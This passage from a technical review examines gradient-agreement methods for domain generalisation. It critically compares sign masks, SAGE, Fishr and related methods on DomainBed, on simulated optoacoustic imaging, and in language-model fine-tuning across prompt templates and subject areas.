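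Ballas and Diou also prove that neither term limits the other, because V and h can vary independently. A method that aims only for flat minima can therefore leave the alignment term large, and vice versa. The case for flatness depends on the noise, because the curvature term disappears if σ is zero.

The SAGE algorithm combines a search for flat minima with random noise in each update. The noise is proportional to 1 − S, where S is the average cosine between the gradients of different environments. In the running example S is 0.51, so the noise is about half what it would be if the gradients were at right angles. The noise affects a as much as b and c, because S is a single value for the whole gradient.

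The methods differ in what they compare and what they change:

| Method | Quantity compared | Conflict | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-variance penalty | average gradients | any difference | the objective |
| Fish | inner products | zero or negative | the objective, approximately |
| Fishr | variance within environments | unequal variances | the objective |
| PCGrad | cosine | negative | the update |
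| Gradient-Guided Annealing | lowest cosine | no fixed cut-off | the weights, early in training |
| Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching | movements of separate copies | a mixture poorly served by the average | the update |
| SAGE | average cosine | any value below 1 | noise in the update |

### Dropping the most consistent parts

In *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters* (2023), Michalkiewicz, Faraki and colleagues compute a signal-to-noise ratio for each parameter by dividing its squared average gradient by the gradient's variance over the examples in a batch. At each training step, they switch off parts of the network where this ratio is highest, which is almost the opposite of masking disagreement. Temporarily losing its most predictive features forces the network to learn less dominant ones, which may hold in more domains.

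In the three environments of the running example, the ratio would be 150 for a, 0.6 for b and 1.5 for c. The method would switch off a first, even though a has the best agreement under every other rule.

It still achieved competitive results. On PACS, Michalkiewicz and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which patches of the network's internal features to switch off. Random choice gave 79.2% accuracy, gradient size 83.2%, and signal-to-noise ratio 84.4%. Most of the gain over random choice therefore came from switching off influential parts, whichever measure identified them. In another version, which switches off whole feature channels, the ratio beat gradient size by only 0.1 points.

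These results count against the idea that a network should keep the most consistent pattern. A pattern that helps nearly every example may be an easy shortcut, like colour in Colored MNIST. The results are weaker evidence against sign masks, because the ratio measures consistency between examples rather than between environments. The switched-off parts also return in later steps, whereas a mask can block a parameter for as long as its signs disagree. The method raised the network's overall signal-to-noise ratio during training and made its gradients more similar across examples, which fits the view that aligned gradients accompany good generalisation.

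The paper's text and a figure caption describe switching off the highest ratios, but the printed formula for the mask would keep them and switch off the rest. If the experiments followed the formula, they would support keeping consistent gradients instead.

Oh, Chae and Sim (2026) tested the agreeing part of a gradient on its own in *Spectral Gradient Surgery for Domain-Generalizable Dataset Distillation*. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images, here ten per class. Its gradients change the images' pixels rather than a model's parameters. They split each gradient into spatial frequencies and weight each frequency by the size of the summed gradients divided by the sum of their sizes. For ordinary numbers such as the gradients of c, this weight would be 1.9/2.1 = 0.90.

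They then trained classifiers on the synthetic images and tested them on a collection of digits from an unseen domain:

| Gradient used to make the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 65.1% |
| Agreeing part only | 64.9% |
| Domain-specific part only | 44.7% |
| Agreeing and domain-specific parts | 65.1% |
| All three | 67.7% |

The agreeing part contained nearly all the useful information, but removing the domain-specific part did not improve generalisation. Images made from the agreeing part alone showed clear digits in very uniform styles. Adding both parts to the plain gradient helped, but the comparison doesn't include adding only the agreeing part, so it is unclear how much the domain-specific part contributed.

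The result suggests that sign masks may discard useful variety when they filter out disagreement. This is only indirect evidence, because a classifier trained on synthetic images relies on those images for variety, whereas a mask on a model's parameters does not change the training images.

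## Benchmark results against empirical risk minimisation

The shortcuts in ordinary photographs are unknown, so tests on them can only measure accuracy in a new environment. Most comparisons use DomainBed, software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released for testing domain-generalisation methods under equal conditions. On average, neither the AND-mask nor the SAND-mask beats ERM on DomainBed. Papers on methods based on angles, gradient variance or a search report average gains of up to about three points, but a better pretrained network raises ERM's accuracy by nearly twelve points.

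### How DomainBed works

DomainBed has seven image datasets, each divided into domains:

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains | What differs between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 70,000 | 2 | 3 | how colour relates to the label |
| Rotated MNIST | 70,000 | 10 | 6 | angle of the digit, from 0° to 75° |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | 4 | source of the photographs |
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | 4 | art, cartoon, photograph or sketch |
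| Office-Home | 15,588 | 65 | 4 | art, clip art, product image or photograph |
| TerraIncognita | 24,788 | 10 | 4 | location of a wildlife camera |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | 6 | style, from quick drawings to photographs |

The software holds out one domain, trains on the others, measures accuracy on the held-out one, and repeats this for every domain. A method therefore trains on two domains in Colored MNIST, five in Rotated MNIST and DomainNet, and three in the rest. The two MNIST datasets use a small network with random initial weights. The other five use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

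For each test domain, a method gets 20 random settings of the learning rate, batch size and other hyperparameters. The whole search runs three times with new seeds, and the error bars are standard errors over these runs of the search. Training-domain validation uses a held-out 20% of each training domain. Oracle selection uses 20% of the test domain but compares only the final state of each run, which rules out early stopping. A third selection rule holds out each training domain in turn for validation. Shahtalebi and colleagues skipped it because of the compute it requires, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that it generally chose worse settings than training-domain validation.

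In the first DomainBed study, no method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point under any of the three model-selection rules. ERM also beat the best earlier published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example. They suspect that a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning explain this. Many earlier gains over ERM may therefore have depended on a weak version of ERM.

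Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The masks have no such rule for the agreement threshold τ, although its best value varies widely between problems.

### The masks on DomainBed

Shahtalebi and colleagues ran both masks on DomainBed in 2021 and took the ERM results from the benchmark's published tables. The next table gives accuracies in per cent. The averages also include Colored MNIST.

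| Dataset | ERM, training-domain | AND-mask, training-domain | SAND-mask, training-domain | ERM, oracle | AND-mask, oracle | SAND-mask, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 97.4 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.1 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 44.6 | 42.9 | 53.0 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
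| DomainNet | 40.9 | 37.2 | 32.1 | 41.3 | 37.9 | 32.3 |
| Average of all seven | 66.6 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 67.5 | 67.2 |

In these rows, a mask beats ERM only on VLCS with training-domain validation, where the AND-mask leads by 0.6 points. Nearly all of that lead comes from one of the four test domains, where the AND-mask scored 76.8 ± 2.6 and ERM 74.6 ± 1.3. With oracle selection, the AND-mask is 1.2 points behind ERM on the same dataset, so the gain is probably noise.

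The masks' shortfalls on DomainNet are much too large to be noise. With training-domain validation, the AND-mask scores 3.7 points below ERM and the SAND-mask 8.8 points below, and no error bar exceeds 0.6. DomainNet accounts for about half of the AND-mask's shortfall in the average and nearly two thirds of the SAND-mask's. On TerraIncognita, ERM's result with training-domain validation (46.1 ± 1.8) is too noisy to separate it from the masks. With oracle selection, the error bars are at most 0.4 and both masks score clearly below ERM.

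On Rotated MNIST, the AND-mask is less accurate than ERM mainly at the two extreme angles. Accuracy falls from 95.9% to 94.8% at 0° and from 96.4% to 95.5% at 75°, but hardly changes at the four angles in between. A method for OOD generalisation ought to help most at the extreme angles, because there the model has to extrapolate beyond the rotations it saw in training.

The differences on PACS and Office-Home are harder to interpret. ERM's accuracy on Office-Home fell from 67.5% in the first DomainBed study to 66.5% in the later tables that Shahtalebi and colleagues used. That drop is as large as the AND-mask's shortfall against ERM on the same dataset, so a one-point gap is weak evidence either way when the baseline comes from someone else's runs.

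Later papers often repeat these results. The DomainBed table of Ramé and colleagues has figures for both masks that match the oracle results above almost exactly, including the error bars. Ballas and Diou (2025) give the AND-mask the same accuracies as the training-domain results. These tables therefore add no independent evidence about the masks.

### Why the masks might fall short

These benchmark runs do not distinguish between several plausible explanations. One is that the datasets contain few shortcuts that a mask can remove. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, outside Colored MNIST, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. For example, a sketch of a dog has the same label as a photograph of one. The network has to recognise dogs in an unfamiliar style, and blocking updates does not teach it new styles. This would explain why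 the masks don't improve results, but not why they make them worse.

The small number of environments may explain why the masks fail to improve on empirical risk minimisation, but it is a weaker explanation for why they sometimes do worse. With three training environments, even requiring every gradient to agree in sign is a weak filter. But the clearest losses are on DomainNet and Rotated MNIST, which have five training environments. Running the masks on DomainNet with two, three, four and five training domains would separate the effect of the number of environments from the effect of the dataset.

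Small batches may matter more, especially on DomainNet. By default each domain supplies 32 images per step, but DomainNet has 345 classes. If all classes are equally common, a given class appears in one domain's batch with probability

1 − (344/345)³² = 0.089

and in all five batches with probability 0.089⁵, or about 1 in 180,000.

This affects the network's output layer, which has a separate set of weights for each class. The features that a ResNet-50 passes to this layer are never negative. If a domain's batch contains no zebras, the gradients for the zebra weights are therefore positive or zero, and gradient descent lowers the score for "zebra". If the batch contains a zebra, the gradients are usually negative and the score rises. Under a unanimous vote, the weights can rise only when the batches from all five domains contain a zebra in the same step. Over 5,000 steps, that would happen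 about nine times for all 345 classes combined. If four matching signs are enough, it would happen about 500 times, or once or twice per class. In ordinary training, a zebra in any of the five batches is usually enough to raise the weights, and 37% of steps include at least one.

A strict mask would therefore let the output layer learn almost nothing about DomainNet's classes, for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. The problem should be much smaller on PACS, where a given class appears in all three batches 98% of the time, and intermediate on Office-Home, where this happens 6% of the time. Drawing the same classes from every domain at each step would remove the problem and show how much of the loss it causes.

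The search over τ may have hidden some of this damage. Shahtalebi and colleagues drew τ uniformly between 0 and 1, so about a third of the AND-mask's trials with three training environments were equivalent to ordinary training. With five environments the share is a fifth, or about four trials out of 20. If the masked trials on DomainNet failed, validation would have chosen the best of these four, which would usually be worse than the best of ERM's 20. That alone could produce a loss of a few points. The SAND-mask never reduces exactly to ordinary training, because its weights also depend on how much the gradients differ in size, and its accuracy is lower still. This explanation fits the results, but confirming it would require the accuracy for each value of τ, which the tables do not give.

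The other settings also suited the masks poorly. On the natural images, the DomainBed search covered learning rates from 0.00001 to about 0.0003 and weight decay up to 0.01, whereas Parascandolo and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 1 for both. On the MNIST datasets it used no weight decay, so parameters that the mask blocked kept their random starting values. The learning rate may matter less than the recommendation suggests, because Adam largely makes up for the smaller gradients that masking produces.

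The last of these explanations is slow training, since DomainBed gives every method the same number of steps and a mask removes part of each update. The results on DomainNet look like those of a network that has not finished learning. The AND-mask gets between 88% and 94% of ERM's accuracy on each of the six test domains, and the SAND-mask between 74% and 82%, so the shortfall is not limited to one style of image. Choosing settings with test data barely improves either mask's accuracy, which suggests that the network trained poorly under all 20 settings.

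ERM seems to benefit from longer training on DomainNet. Ballas and Diou allow 15,000 training steps on it, three times as many as on their other datasets, and report 43.8% accuracy for ERM, compared with 40.9% in the 2021 results. Other differences between the two protocols could also contribute. Their table still lists the AND-mask at 37.2%, the figure from the older protocol, so its gap to ERM looks almost twice as large as in the 2021 comparison.

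### Five simulated environments in medical imaging

Vera and colleagues avoided some of these problems in their 2023 study of optoacoustic imaging. They fixed τ at 0.4, which requires at least four of five signs to match, or at 0.8, which requires all five, so the mask was active in every masked run. The task also has no classes that could be missing from a batch.

In optoacoustic imaging, a laser pulse slightly heats tissue, which expands and sends out a pressure wave. Ultrasonic sensors around the tissue record the wave, and an algorithm reconstructs an image from their signals. Vera and colleagues simulated this process for images of blood vessels in the retina. They used a simple formula to produce a rough reconstruction, then trained a neural network to remove the errors.

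Four experiments each varied one property of the equipment or the tissue: the error in the sensors' positions, the number of sensors, the angle they cover, or the error in the assumed speed of sound. In the second experiment, the training environments had 8, 16, 32, 56 and 64 sensors. One test environment was similar to these, with 48 sensors, and the other was well outside their range, with 4.

The next table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better:

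| Property varied | Test environment | Pooled training | AND-mask, τ = 0.4 | AND-mask, τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor position | similar | 28.75 | 30.24 | 27.38 |
| Sensor position | outside the range | 19.88 | 19.95 | 20.46 |
| Number of sensors | similar | 24.85 | 25.05 | 24.31 |
| Number of sensors | outside the range | 14.14 | 14.16 | 14.11 |
| Angle covered | similar | 20.97 | 20.94 | 21.04 |
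| Angle covered | outside the range | 12.99 | 13.27 | 13.02 |
| Speed of sound | similar | 25.74 | 25.91 | 26.13 |
| Speed of sound | outside the range | 19.26 | 19.13 | 19.20 |

With the better of the two thresholds chosen for each row, the mask beats pooled training in seven of the eight rows. But that choice uses the test results, which favours the mask. With τ fixed at 0.4, the mask is better in six rows and ahead by 0.26 decibels on average, while at 0.8 it is better in four and behind by 0.12 decibels. Most differences are small, and Vera and colleagues give no error bars.

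The largest gain, 1.5 decibels, comes from varying the sensor positions, but the stricter threshold loses 1.4 in the same row. The choice of training environments may explain this. The position errors were 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. If these are percentages of the 10 mm distance to the sensors, the first four errors are far smaller than an image pixel and only the fifth is larger, so four of the environments are nearly identical. At τ = 0.4, a gradient component is kept when those four agree on its sign, even if the fifth disagrees. That would suit a test environment with no position error. At τ = 0.8 all five must agree, which would suit a test environment with an error of 1.5%, where the stricter threshold did better.

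No such pattern holds across the experiments. For the angle covered, Vera and colleagues write that τ = 0.4 was again better in the similar environment and τ = 0.8 in the other, but three of their four quality measures show the opposite. When the speed of sound was outside the training range, pooled training did slightly better than either threshold. Vera and colleagues suggest that with so little data (360 original images, before rotations and shifts), discarding information can do more harm than learning a shortcut. For this reason they consider their set-up unfavourable to the mask, and they expect the mask to be better suited to larger datasets.

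### Gains from angles, variance and search

Several methods that compare gradients in other ways have higher reported averages than ERM. In the next table, the first three rows are averages over all seven DomainBed datasets with oracle selection. The other rows exclude the two MNIST datasets and use training-domain validation.

| Method | Pretrained network | ERM | Method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
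| AND-mask | ResNet-50 | 68.7 | 67.5 | −1.2 |
| Fish | ResNet-50 | 68.7 | 69.1 | +0.4 |
| Fishr | ResNet-50 | 68.7 | 70.8 | +2.1 |
| Gradient-Guided Annealing | ResNet-50 | 63.9 | 66.3 | +2.4 |
| Gradient-Guided Annealing | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.5 | 77.1 | +1.6 |
| SAGE | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.5 | 78.9 | +3.4 |

Three quarters of Fishr's advantage comes from Colored MNIST, where oracle selection helps it most. On the other six datasets, Fishr averages 71.1% and ERM 70.5% in the results of Ramé and colleagues. Fishr matches or beats ERM on all six, which neither mask does, and its 1.8-point gain on Office-Home is well outside the error bars. But CORAL, an older method that matches the mean and covariance of features across domains and does not compare gradients, averages 71.0% on the same six.

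Excluding Colored MNIST, Fish averages 70.3%, just below ERM. It beats ERM by 2.1 points on DomainNet but trails it by 2.2 on TerraIncognita. In a later comparison by Ballas and Diou, which uses training-domain validation on the five natural-image datasets, Fish and ERM both average 63.9%.

Gradient-Guided Annealing, which searches for weights where the environments' gradients agree, improves on ERM more consistently. With a ResNet-50 it beats ERM on all five datasets, by between 1.4 points on DomainNet and 4.5 on TerraIncognita. The gains on PACS and Office-Home depend on which ERM baseline is used. Ballas and Diou's main paper reports ERM scores of 85.5% on PACS and 66.5% on Office-Home, which give gains of 1.8 and 2.0 points. Their supplementary tables report 84.2% and 67.6%, which give gains of 3.1 and 0.9 points. These differences nearly cancel in the average.

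The search also has settings that ERM lacks. It runs from step 100 to step 200 on three of the datasets, from step 500 to step 600 on TerraIncognita, and in two separate periods on PACS. Ballas and Diou do not explain how they chose these periods. If they chose them by comparing results on the test domains, part of the gain would come from tuning.

It is also unclear whether the gains come from removing shortcuts. On Colored MNIST, where the shortcut is known, Ballas and Diou report an average accuracy of 51.9% for the search and 51.7% for ERM. In the hardest case, where the colours are reversed at test time, the search gets 11.5%, whereas a classifier that used only shape would get 75%. The search may lead training to a better region of parameter space for other reasons.

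Ballas and Diou also added the search to existing methods. It raised most methods' average scores over four datasets by about a point, but the AND-mask's by only 0.3. The AND-mask gained 1.2 points on Office-Home and lost 0.4 on TerraIncognita. The figures without the search came from earlier papers, so differences in training set-up may account for some of these changes.

### How much pretraining matters

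The two rows for Gradient-Guided Annealing give a rough idea of how much pretraining contributes. Ballas and Diou (2026) replaced the ResNet-50 with a ViT-B/16, an image transformer, pretrained with CLIP on images paired with captions. ERM's average rose from 63.9% to 75.5%. This gain of 11.6 points is more than three times the largest advantage over ERM in the table, though the architecture changed along with the pretraining.

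With CLIP in place of the ResNet-50, the search's advantage over ERM shrank on every dataset, falling from 1.4 points to 0.3 on DomainNet. But ERM also made fewer errors with CLIP, and the search removed nearly the same share of them on average, 6.5% compared with 6.6% for the ResNet-50. The smaller gain in points therefore doesn't necessarily mean that better pretraining makes the method less useful.

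There is less evidence on how pretraining affects sign masks. On PACS, Mansilla and colleagues' version of the AND-mask gained 1.9 points with AlexNet, an older and weaker pretrained network, whereas the AND-mask lost 1.1 points with a ResNet-50. A strong pretrained network may already have the features that hold across styles, so that a mask adds little and mainly hinders training. However, the two experiments also differed in their thresholds, batches and tuning. A fair test would change only the starting weights, but the 2026 comparison does not include the masks.

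SAGE has the highest average in that comparison, but on Office-Home, agreement between gradients accounts for little of its advantage over ERM. SAGE scores 87.1% and ERM 84.1%. When Ballas and Diou remove the noise that responds to gradient disagreement, SAGE still scores 86.8%, so the noise contributes 0.3 of the 3.0 points. They report this test only for Office-Home.

The results for the other methods come from an earlier paper, so small differences are uncertain here too. On DomainNet, all the others score between 58.4% and 60.2%, while SAGE gets 63.4%. A gap that large could reflect a better method or a different training set-up. The table also has an arithmetic error in Fish's average. The printed figure is 75.0%, below ERM, but Fish's five accuracies average 76.3%, which is above ERM and close to the methods that only look for flat minima.

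Using CLIP also weakens the benchmark as a test of OOD generalisation. CLIP's training images came from the web and probably included many sketches, cartoons and pieces of clip art. Holding out the PACS sketches during fine-tuning does not make sketches new to the network, so its accuracy on them partly measures how well fine-tuning preserves what it learned in pretraining.

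## Gradient agreement in language-model fine-tuning

The image benchmarks are limited to the domains that people have collected. With language models, researchers can create environments by rewording a prompt or moving a reasoning problem into another subject. Two studies from 2026 combined gradients across such environments. Both report benefits, but accuracy in both studies depends more on the training data and its arrangement than on how the gradients are combined.

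### Phrasings and subjects as environments

A prompt template is the fixed wording around an example. One template might ask for the best option, and another might describe someone hesitating between two options. If each template is an environment, the invariant mechanism is the relation between the content of a question and its answer, and a shortcut is anything that works only with a particular wording. Unlike environments such as hospitals or cameras, templates can all share the same examples, in which case their gradients differ only because of the wording.

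However, a model has to understand a template before it can answer the question. Learning to read an unusual wording is useful even though it produces gradients specific to one template, just as learning to castle is useful even if only one chess book has puzzles that need it.

A medical problem and a legal problem can require the same chain of reasoning with different vocabulary, so gradients that agree across subject areas might reflect the reasoning.

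### How much templates disagree

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, trains models on 48 datasets with several human-written templates each and tests them on 11 datasets from types of task that do not occur in training. It fine-tunes all the weights of two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, it uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and, for each large weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it.

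Sadrieh measured the disagreement between templates in the two Llama models only:

| Measure | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between two templates' gradients | 0.543 | 0.549 |
| Lowest cosine between any two templates | 0.294 | 0.286 |
| Parameters with conflicting signs | 57.2% | 63.9% |
| Gradient length lost by averaging | 19.7% | 17.5% |

These are averages over training. The cosines are well above zero, so PCGrad, which acts only on negative cosines, would rarely change anything. A parameter counts as conflicting if its gradient is positive for at least one template and negative for at least one other.

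A conflict rate of 57% is much lower than the roughly 90% expected from random signs. The 90% is an average over the datasets' actual numbers of usable templates, which have a mean of 5.3. All templates agree on the remaining 43% of the parameters.

The average cosine is enough to explain both the sign conflict and the lost length. If the components are normally distributed and any two templates have a correlation of ½, the signs of n templates conflict with probability

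(n − 1)/(n + 1)

This is 67% for five templates, and 65% averaged over the thesis's datasets. Similarly, if n gradients have equal length and a cosine of c between every pair, averaging them leaves this fraction of the length:

√((1 + (n − 1)c)/n)

With n = 5 and c = 0.543, the fraction is 0.80, a loss of 20%. The conflicts are about what one would expect from five moderately similar gradients, although Sadrieh treats them as interference that training should resolve.

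Conflict is most common in the early layers. In the attention parts of the 8B model, it falls from 81% in the first layer to 57% in the last. Sadrieh suggests that later layers depend less on the surface form of the prompt, which would fit the idea that templates are environments.

But gradients also conflict when there is no difference between environments. *GRAIN* describes two fine-tuning runs of the language model RoBERTa-large that used different random seeds and split every batch into two random groups. In the run that failed, 43% of steps had both a negative cosine between the two groups' gradients and unusually small gradients, compared with 12% in the successful run. The thesis has no comparison with random groups, so some of the conflict it reports may be unrelated to the wording.

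### Electing a sign

Sadrieh adapts *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), a method for merging whole models fine-tuned for different tasks into one model without further training. Plain averaging shrinks changes that matter to only one model and partly cancels changes in opposite directions. TIES-Merging is designed to prevent both problems.

Prompt-TIES applies the same idea to gradients at every training step:

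1. Compute a separate gradient for each template, using the same examples.
2. In each gradient, set the smallest 20% of the components to zero.
3. For each parameter, add up what remains. The sign of the sum is the elected sign.
4. Average only the gradients with the elected sign, ignoring zeros and opposing gradients, and pass the result to the optimiser.

Prompt-DARE replaces the second step with random deletion. It sets each component to zero with probability 0.2 and divides the others by 0.8, which keeps the expected gradient the same.

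Suppose the three environments of the running example are templates. The table shows the election without trimming, and then with each template's smallest component set to zero:

| Parameter | Plain average | AND-mask, τ = 1 | Elected sign | Trimmed, then elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| b | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.80 |
| c | 0.63 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The AND-mask blocks the update to c because the templates' gradients for c differ in sign. Sign election discards the opposing gradient, so c moves further than under plain averaging. With a learning rate of 0.1, this larger step raises the third template's loss by 0.010, compared with 0.006 under plain averaging.

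Trimming can make an update even more specific to one environment. For b, it removes the two gradients of 0.1 and leaves only the 2.8. The same happens in the chess example, where the arrows have gradients of 3 and 0. Prompt-TIES leaves out the zero and gives the arrows an update of 3, while the update for chess stays at 1. This suits the original purpose of TIES, which is to preserve what each model learned for its own task, but a defence against shortcuts needs to do the opposite.

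The elected sign can also differ from the majority sign, because it depends on the total size of the gradients with each sign. For gradients of 0.1, 0.1 and −2.8, the elected sign is negative, while the majority vote of Rinaldi and colleagues would be positive. GradDrop also weighs the two signs by size, but chooses between them at random.

Without trimming, the elected sign is always the sign of the plain average, so the election changes how far a parameter moves but never its direction. Sadrieh trained with AdamW, which, like Adam, cancels any steady difference in gradient size, so the election has an effect mainly when the amount of disagreement varies from step to step.

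The 20% trim is much milder than in the original method, where Yadav and colleagues removed 80% of each model's changes and kept only the largest 20%, because this hardly affected the individual models' performance. Those changes had accumulated over a whole fine-tuning run, whereas a gradient from one batch is much noisier. Sadrieh did not tune the trimming level and leaves open how much of a template gradient can be removed without harming training.

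### Steadier answers without higher accuracy

For each example, the thesis scores a model's answer under each template by its overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1, and measures robustness by the variance of these scores across templates. It averages this variance only over examples that the model can solve with at least one template, because a model that is always wrong would otherwise look robust.

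On the test tasks, the two fully fine-tuned models had these average scores and variances:

| Training method | Llama 1B, score | Llama 1B, variance | Qwen 0.6B, score | Qwen 0.6B, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All templates shuffled | 0.522 | 0.114 | 0.548 | 0.124 |
| One template per batch | 0.540 | 0.115 | 0.539 | 0.124 |
| Every template for each example | 0.504 | 0.119 | 0.547 | 0.111 |
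| Prompt-TIES | 0.500 | 0.067 | 0.541 | 0.056 |
| Prompt-DARE | 0.481 | 0.063 | 0.540 | 0.056 |

The fairest baseline for the merging methods is the third row, which uses the same kind of batch but averages the gradients. Compared with it, merging reduced the variance by 44% to 50% and slightly lowered the average score. The thesis's text describes the merging methods as the most accurate on Qwen 0.6B as well as the most robust, but shuffling has the higher score in its results table.

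The reduction in variance is much smaller with the thesis's other scoring method, which checks whether the model ranks the correct answer highest in a list of possible answers. By that measure, Prompt-TIES lowers the variance by 11% on Llama 1B and 2% on Qwen 0.6B. Sadrieh considers the ranking score less informative, because real users do not supply a list of answers and the ranking can stay the same while the generated text changes. But the baseline variance on Llama 1B is higher by this measure, at 0.170, so there was more room to reduce it.

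The results on new examples from the training tasks are also puzzling. Prompt-TIES again halves the variance on Llama 1B, from 0.030 to 0.015, but the average, best-template and worst-template scores all change by less than half a point. The average divergence between the output distributions for different templates stays at 0.026, even though lower variance on these tasks generally went with lower divergence across the methods in the thesis. It is therefore unclear what the drop in variance reflects.

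Sadrieh also compared individual answers to six cause-and-effect questions, each phrased seven ways. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer to every phrasing of four of the questions, though one of those answers was wrong. It got 29 of the 42 answers right, compared with 20 for shuffled training. But these were the six questions on which the shuffled model's answers had varied most, so almost any other model would have looked steadier on them.

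With LoRA, the merging methods are no longer the best. On Llama 8B, Prompt-TIES has a variance of 0.026, compared with 0.034 for plain averaging, but a method that penalises differences between the templates' output distributions gets 0.022. On Qwen 8B, Prompt-TIES does slightly worse than plain averaging. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA updates not sharing a coordinate system. That is a known problem when merging models whose LoRA matrices were trained separately, but here all the template gradients are for the same matrices at the same point in training. The models trained with LoRA are also larger than the others, so the experiment cannot show that LoRA is responsible.

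Shuffling all the templates gave the highest average score on three of the four models, and using one template per batch was best on the fourth, Llama 1B. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), a companion paper that does not include the merging methods, favours one template per batch because it most reliably improves the score on the worst template. On Llama 1B, the worst template scored 0.363 with this method, compared with 0.210 when training used a single template.

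Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute the weaker results of mixing all templates in one batch to conflicting gradients. But putting the templates in separate batches does not remove the conflict, because steps in opposite directions cancel much as opposing gradients do. A simpler explanation is that a batch with five versions of every example has room for only a fifth as many different examples. Keeping the number of different examples per batch fixed would separate the two explanations.

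### Matched problems in four subjects

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* applies gradient agreement to distillation, in which a small model trains on worked solutions from a larger one. It uses subject areas as environments. GPT-4.5 extracted the logical structure of 50,000 problems and rewrote each in four versions, one each for mathematics, medicine, law and science. Quality checks left 39,000 sets of four matched problems. The student model, LLaMA-2-7B, trained on 80% of these sets using LoRA.

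At each step, Invariant Gradient Alignment (IGA) computes a gradient for each subject and multiplies each component of their average by

exp(−τV)

Here V is the variance of the component across the four subjects. The symbol τ is not an agreement threshold in this formula. It sets how steeply the weight falls as the variance rises, and the main experiments use 0.5. On the running example, that gives:

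| Parameter | Variance | Weight | Average | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.007 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| b | 1.62 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| c | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

The mask reduces b, whose signs agree, much more than c, whose signs conflict. This is useful if b is a shortcut in the third environment. In the chess example, the update for the arrows falls from 1.5 to 0.49, below the 1.0 for chess.

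As τ grows, the paper's exponential mask blocks every component whose gradients are not exactly equal. It therefore does not approach the AND-mask, which the paper describes as its limit for large τ. With τ = 2, b has a weight of 0.04 and c a weight of 0.58, whereas a full-agreement AND-mask gives b a weight of 1 and c a weight of 0.

Like the SAND-mask, the exponential mask depends on the scale of the gradients. If the chess gradients were a hundred times smaller, the arrows would have a weight of 0.9999 and again get the larger update. A weight below 0.9 requires a variance above 0.21. In the successful RoBERTa-large run from *GRAIN*, a quarter of the steps had a gradient length below about 24. Even if every environment's gradient had a length of 100, at most about 47,000 of that model's 355 million parameters could have a weight below 0.9.

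The paper does not mention rescaling V to prevent this, but it reports that changing τ from 0.5 to 0.1 or 2.0 lowers accuracy by two to three points. That would be surprising if nearly all the weights were close to 1, so either the gradients were unusually large or the software rescaled them.

As printed, IGA's algorithm can also change the LoRA weights in the wrong direction. It applies the mask to a gradient for the full weight matrix, approximates the result as a product of two thin matrices, and uses these as the gradients of the two LoRA matrices. The product does not determine the signs of its factors, and the algorithm has no rule for choosing them. Suppose each LoRA matrix is the single number 1, so their product is 1, and the masked gradient is 4. Its factors can be 2 and 2, or −2 and −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the product of the LoRA matrices should fall to 0.6. The first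 choice changes it to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but the second increases it to 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

### Separating the data from the mask

IGA has the highest accuracy on all four reasoning benchmarks in the paper. The comparison below, in per cent, is for the Advanced Reasoning Benchmark, a collection of graduate-level problems:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1 |
| IGA with one subject | 65.8 |
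| IGA with four unmatched problems | 73.6 |
| Matched problems, plain average | 75.1 |
| Matched problems, binary AND-mask | 77.3 |
| Matched problems, exponential mask | 79.4 |

At face value, the matched data account for 10.0 of the 14.3 points between ordinary fine-tuning and the full method. The AND-mask adds 2.2 points, and the exponential mask another 2.1.

This breakdown assumes that ordinary fine-tuning did not use the matched problems. The paper's results section implies this by attributing part of IGA's lead to its data. But the appendix states that the ordinary baseline used the full matched dataset, and that the same baseline without this data reached 63.9%. By that comparison, the matched data add only 1.2 points.

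If the appendix is right, the gap between 65.1% and 75.1% is hard to explain, because ordinary training on the pooled problems also follows their average gradient. Grouping the four versions in one batch, or the extra processing of the LoRA gradients, could make some difference, but ten points is a large gap. Plain averaging would also beat every rival method in the paper, including the SAND-mask at 71.4% and PCGrad at 70.5%. If those methods lacked the matched data, their scores provide little evidence about the value of the exponential mask.

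The benchmark may not test unseen subjects either. Its training split leaves out law and biology, but the matched problems include legal reasoning and biological inference, so training on them exposes the model to the subjects that were supposed to be new.

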